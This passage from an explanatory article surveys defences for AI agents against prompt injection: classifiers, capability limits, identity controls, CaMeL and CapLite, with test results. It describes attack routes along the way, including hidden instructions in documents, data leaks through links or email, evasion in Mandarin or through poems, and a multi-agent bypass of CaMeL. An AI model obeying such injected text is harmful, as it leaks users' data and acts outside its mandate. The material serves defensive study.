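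The output checks also don't catch false replies. An instruction in the brochure could make the model recommend its hotel over a cheaper one, and the answer would pass every filter because it contains no code, image or link. If the assistant has an email account, an attacker may not need the browser, because the model can email the bookings itself. Microsoft notes that even a tool that sends no text can leak a little information. If an outsider can see whether the assistant used the tool, an injected instruction can reveal a private fact by making the assistant use the tool only when that fact is true.

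## Defences that guests recommended

Once an assistant can send email, a company also needs defences that work before the reply reaches a browser. Guests on Rajan's shows recommended ways to detect a hijacked agent, limit what it can do and control whose permissions it uses.

Some guests sell something related to their advice, including Graham Neray and Jasson Casey, whose companies sponsored their episodes. Edward Wu recommended treating prompt injection like an insider threat, and his company, Dropzone AI, sells software for investigating alerts. Dev Rishi's employer, Rubrik, sells Agent Rewind, which undoes agents' mistakes. Outsiders have tested only some of the recommended defences.

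### Detecting an attack

An input classifier checks text before it enters the prompt and blocks anything that looks like an injection. An output classifier checks the model's output for signs of a successful attack, such as private data in a web address. The chapter list for Leonard Tang's May 2025 episode of the AI Security Podcast recommends precise classifiers for both input and output.

Suppose a filter has a 99% chance of stopping each injection attempt, independent of the others. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the attacker has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker reaches even odds after 69 attempts.

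Real attempts are not independent. A filter that blocks an email today will probably block the same email tomorrow, so an attacker who sends it 500 times may never succeed. But an attacker who finds a kind of text that the filter misses may succeed nearly every time. On the Cloud Security Podcast in February 2026, Eduardo Garcia of the security company Check Point discussed the possibilities of writing the attack in Mandarin and of getting passwords out of a model by asking for a poem.

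Attackers can also make an injection resemble the documents around it, as the EchoLeak researchers did. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) compared Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifier with a simpler defence, in which a model paraphrases each retrieved document before the agent reads it. Fewer camouflaged attacks succeeded with paraphrasing than with Llama Guard across three families of leading models. The comparison is weak because Llama Guard is mainly meant to catch harmful content, and the researchers ran only 45 cases per setting for it. Some risk remained in financial tasks whichever defence they used.

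A filter can make an application less useful by blocking legitimate text. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 17.5% of a new set of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, and two detectors each reduced this to 7.5%. The agent still completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, but only 40% with a detector based on DeBERTa, a much smaller model. The figures are all multiples of 2.5%, so the test probably had about 40 cases, and each detector may have prevented only four successful attacks. The difference in completed tasks between the two detectors is too large to be chance.

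Classifiers also take time to run. Damian Hasse's August 2025 episode has a chapter on performance as the biggest challenge in real-time AI security. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that delay and energy use rose with the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a defence generated. Llama Guard was one of the two most resource-intensive defences in that study.

In January 2026, Rishi recommended using small language models as judges that compare each action with the company's policy before the agent carries it out. The policy might say that the travel assistant may email an itinerary only to the traveller. A small model is cheap enough to check every action, and it can catch accidents as well as attacks. But the judge is still a language model, and if it reads the email the agent wants to send, an attacker may have influenced that text too.

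According to the notes to the same episode, Rishi thinks traditional anomaly detection, which flags departures from usual behaviour, fails for AI. Wu's March 2026 episode of the Cloud Security Podcast has a chapter on detecting prompt injection by treating it like an insider threat. Companies find dishonest employees by watching how they use their access, because a login check won't reveal them. A hijacked agent also has a valid account, so a company should investigate if, for example, the travel assistant suddenly reads every employee's bookings.

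Still, an agent's ordinary work can vary much more than an accountant's, so Rishi's objection is a serious one for Wu's approach. Investigation also tends to start after the agent has acted, which may be soon enough to interrupt a long theft but not to stop a single email. Undoing the agent's changes can restore a deleted database but can't reverse the exposure of data that a stranger has already read.

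### Limiting what an agent can do

Some restrictions work even if nobody notices the attack. Elie Bursztein advised in April 2026 that an agent should never read private banking data and then browse the open internet. The application can enforce this by taking away the browsing tool once the agent has opened the bank account. The agent then can't send out the user's balance in a web address, even if it follows an injected instruction. The user loses some convenience, because the agent can't check their savings and then search for a better interest rate. Browsing first is also risky, because the agent may pick up an injected instruction and could then make a payment from the account if it has permission.

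Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, recommends that an agent working without supervision have at most two of three capabilities in any session: reading untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world.

Sounil Yu applied this rule to OpenClaw in May 2026. The episode notes mention only its untrustworthy input and its power to change the system, a combination the rule would allow. But people often also give OpenClaw access to their private files and accounts, which would break the rule. Krebs on Security (2026) reported an attack on the coding assistant Cline that began with a prompt injection and installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

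An email assistant that reads new messages, searches old ones and sends replies has all three capabilities. Its developer could remove any one of them:

| Capability removed | What the user loses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading untrustworthy input | Help with messages from customers, strangers and anyone else not on an approved list | An approved colleague forwards an attacker's text |
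| Accessing private data | Answers that draw on old emails, contacts or the calendar | The assistant sends spam or false promises in the user's name |
| Sending messages and changing things | Automatic replies and filing, so the user must check and send every draft | A false summary misleads the user, or a reply leaks data through an image link |

Private data is hard to remove from an email assistant because the inbox itself is private. One solution is to start a new session for each incoming message and show the assistant only that message. A malicious email could still make the assistant send a foolish reply, but the session would contain no other messages to steal.

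The rule permits all three capabilities if a person supervises the agent, usually by approving its riskier actions. People get tired of approving actions. Resilient Cyber (2026) reported Anthropic research in which experienced users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approval more than 40% of the time. Approval probably works best for rare and serious actions, such as sending a file to a new address.

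In February 2026, Toni de la Fuente, who created the open-source security tool Prowler, gave the narrower rule of never connecting MCP directly to a database. With a direct connection, the agent can run any query that its account allows, so an injected instruction could make it retrieve the whole table of bookings. A developer can instead put a small program between the agent and the database that offers only a few operations, such as looking up one booking by its reference number. However, the agent then can't answer questions the developer didn't anticipate.

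Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* reaches a similar conclusion. Supabase, which hosts databases, tried classifiers and also wrapped query results in warnings not to obey any commands in the results. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and the company now advises customers never to connect agents directly to production data. The advice is fairly persuasive because Supabase has a commercial interest in making its databases easy to use with agents.

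Bursztein's idea of a "mandate" is more ambitious. He compared an agent to a contractor, who has authority to do only the agreed job. If an employee asks for a hotel in Munich, the mandate might allow one booking, for two particular nights, below a certain price. Software would check every action against those terms. The hard part is turning ordinary language into terms that software can check. People leave out details, so the software must either guess them or keep asking. An attacker could also steer the agent to a worse hotel that still meets the mandate's terms, including the price limit.

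The same episode covered "semantic firewalls", which would filter traffic by its meaning, not by attributes such as network address that an ordinary firewall can use. Judging meaning normally takes a language model, so this defence would probably have the same weaknesses as other classifiers.

### Identity and permissions

In the last of their eight predictions for 2026, the hosts treated the confused deputy as an identity problem. When the travel assistant sends a request to cancel a booking, the booking system has to determine whose permissions apply.

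In June 2026, Neray discussed whether an agent should use its user's permissions or have its own. An agent with its user's permissions can do everything the user can, and most employees have more access than they need. Excess access matters less with people, who use judgement and work slowly. An agent can try thousands of actions before anyone notices. A company could instead give each agent its own account with only the access its task requires, but it would have to set up and maintain all those accounts. An agent with its own account can also become a confused deputy if it fetches data for an employee who isn't allowed to see it. The company can avoid this by permitting only actions that both the user and the agent are allowed to take.

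Neray opposed blanket bans on destructive actions because agents need to delete things to do their work. The same command may clear temporary files or wipe a production system, depending on where the agent runs it. He preferred rules for particular data, with people checking the agent's work as it goes. In April 2026, Igor Andriushchenko, head of security at the app-building company Lovable, recommended deny lists for agents. A deny list names forbidden actions, while an allow list names permitted ones and blocks everything else. Deny lists leave agents free to find new ways of doing a task, but an attacker can exploit any dangerous action missing from the list.

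Casey's device-bound identity is mainly a defence against stolen credentials. A password or access token has to be sent to the service that checks it, and an attacker who copies it on the way can use it elsewhere. Beyond Identity's *New Identity Blueprint For a Future with Cloud and AI* (2025), a transcript of Casey's August 2025 conversation with Rajan, describes an alternative based on the security chips in modern phones and computers. The chip signs a message with a secret key that never leaves it, and the service checks the signature to confirm the device's identity.

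Casey would extend this to agents, giving the company a signed record of who authorised which agent, on which machine, with what permissions and for how long. He said the record would be reliable unless someone had compromised the factory that made the chip.

As in the calendar attack, though, an injected instruction can work through the right user and device, and the chip will still sign the request. The Cloud Security Alliance says an identity-centred approach turns prompt injection into an identity and access management problem. That is true if the attacker wants data that the user isn't allowed to see. But if the brochure contains an instruction to email the travel manager's bookings to a stranger, the approach doesn't help when the manager is allowed to read those bookings and the agent is allowed to send email.

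Casey acknowledged part of this problem in Cyber Sentries' *Beyond the Token*, where he said that "knowing an agent's identity is not enough" and that companies also need to see and control what the agent does. Beyond Identity's newer product, Ceros, is meant to enforce policies on agents' use of tools. A policy against emailing strangers could stop the leak by limiting the agent's actions, with or without a device-bound key.

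### Google's layered defence and CaMeL

Google combines several of these methods in Gemini. Its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers, confirmation prompts and filters for images and links. It also describes training the model on examples of attacks and adding text around the prompt that reminds the model to do the user's task and ignore other instructions. Gemini notifies users when it has blocked an attack.

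Getting past several layers is harder for an attacker than fooling one filter. But the layers may fail together, because an instruction that looks harmless to the classifier may also look harmless to the model and the user. Google gave no success rates or costs for the layers. Its figure of more than 99.9% is the share of spam, phishing and malware that Gmail blocks, and does not measure protection against prompt injection.

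CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, limits what a successful injection can do. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a short program for the task. The quarantined model processes the untrusted data but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security policies before each tool call.

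If the travel manager asks CaMeL to find the room price in a brochure and email it to a colleague, the privileged model writes those steps before any model reads the brochure. If the brochure contains a hidden instruction to send everyone's bookings, the quarantined model can't fetch or send them, and the program contains no step that would. The hidden text might still make the quarantined model report a false price. It could also supply a false email address if the program takes the address from the brochure, so CaMeL needs its policies on data as well as the separation between models. The design also works poorly for requests such as "do what this email asks", because the privileged model can't read the email to plan the steps.

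*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, with comparable task performance. Later tests support the security claim, but some found a much larger loss of performance. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested several defences on 15 open models, 13 of them small. These included the paper's own design, also called CapLite, and Progent, in which the agent's model writes a policy on permitted actions and code enforces it.

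| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed when not under attack | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL did badly on ordinary tasks partly because small models often can't write working programs. With one model, 68% of runs never produced one. Progent's policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, and in the two model families that the researchers compared by size, larger models let more attacks through. This is a bad sign for Bursztein's mandates if a model has to write them.

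CapLite is similar to a mandate, but no model has to write it. The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside text. Code then allows an action only if its recipient, amount or other target appears in the user's request. If the user asks the agent to pay whoever sent the latest invoice, the code stops and requires confirmation. The guarantee doesn't cover false answers or the wording of a message. With CapLite, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without a defence.

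The number of extra tokens CaMeL uses varies with the model and the task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each, output tokens rose almost 35-fold, but the extra models cost only $5.40 in total. That might be a reasonable price for an agent that makes payments, though the tasks it no longer completes could matter more to the company than the extra tokens.

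*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. It tested three agents that each used CaMeL. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinating agent treated the result as untrusted, but included it in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent trusted the whole request, and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address as well as messaging the colleague.

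The researchers addressed this by passing instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. They had turned off CaMeL's policies on data, so these figures measure only how well it protects an agent's choice of actions. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.
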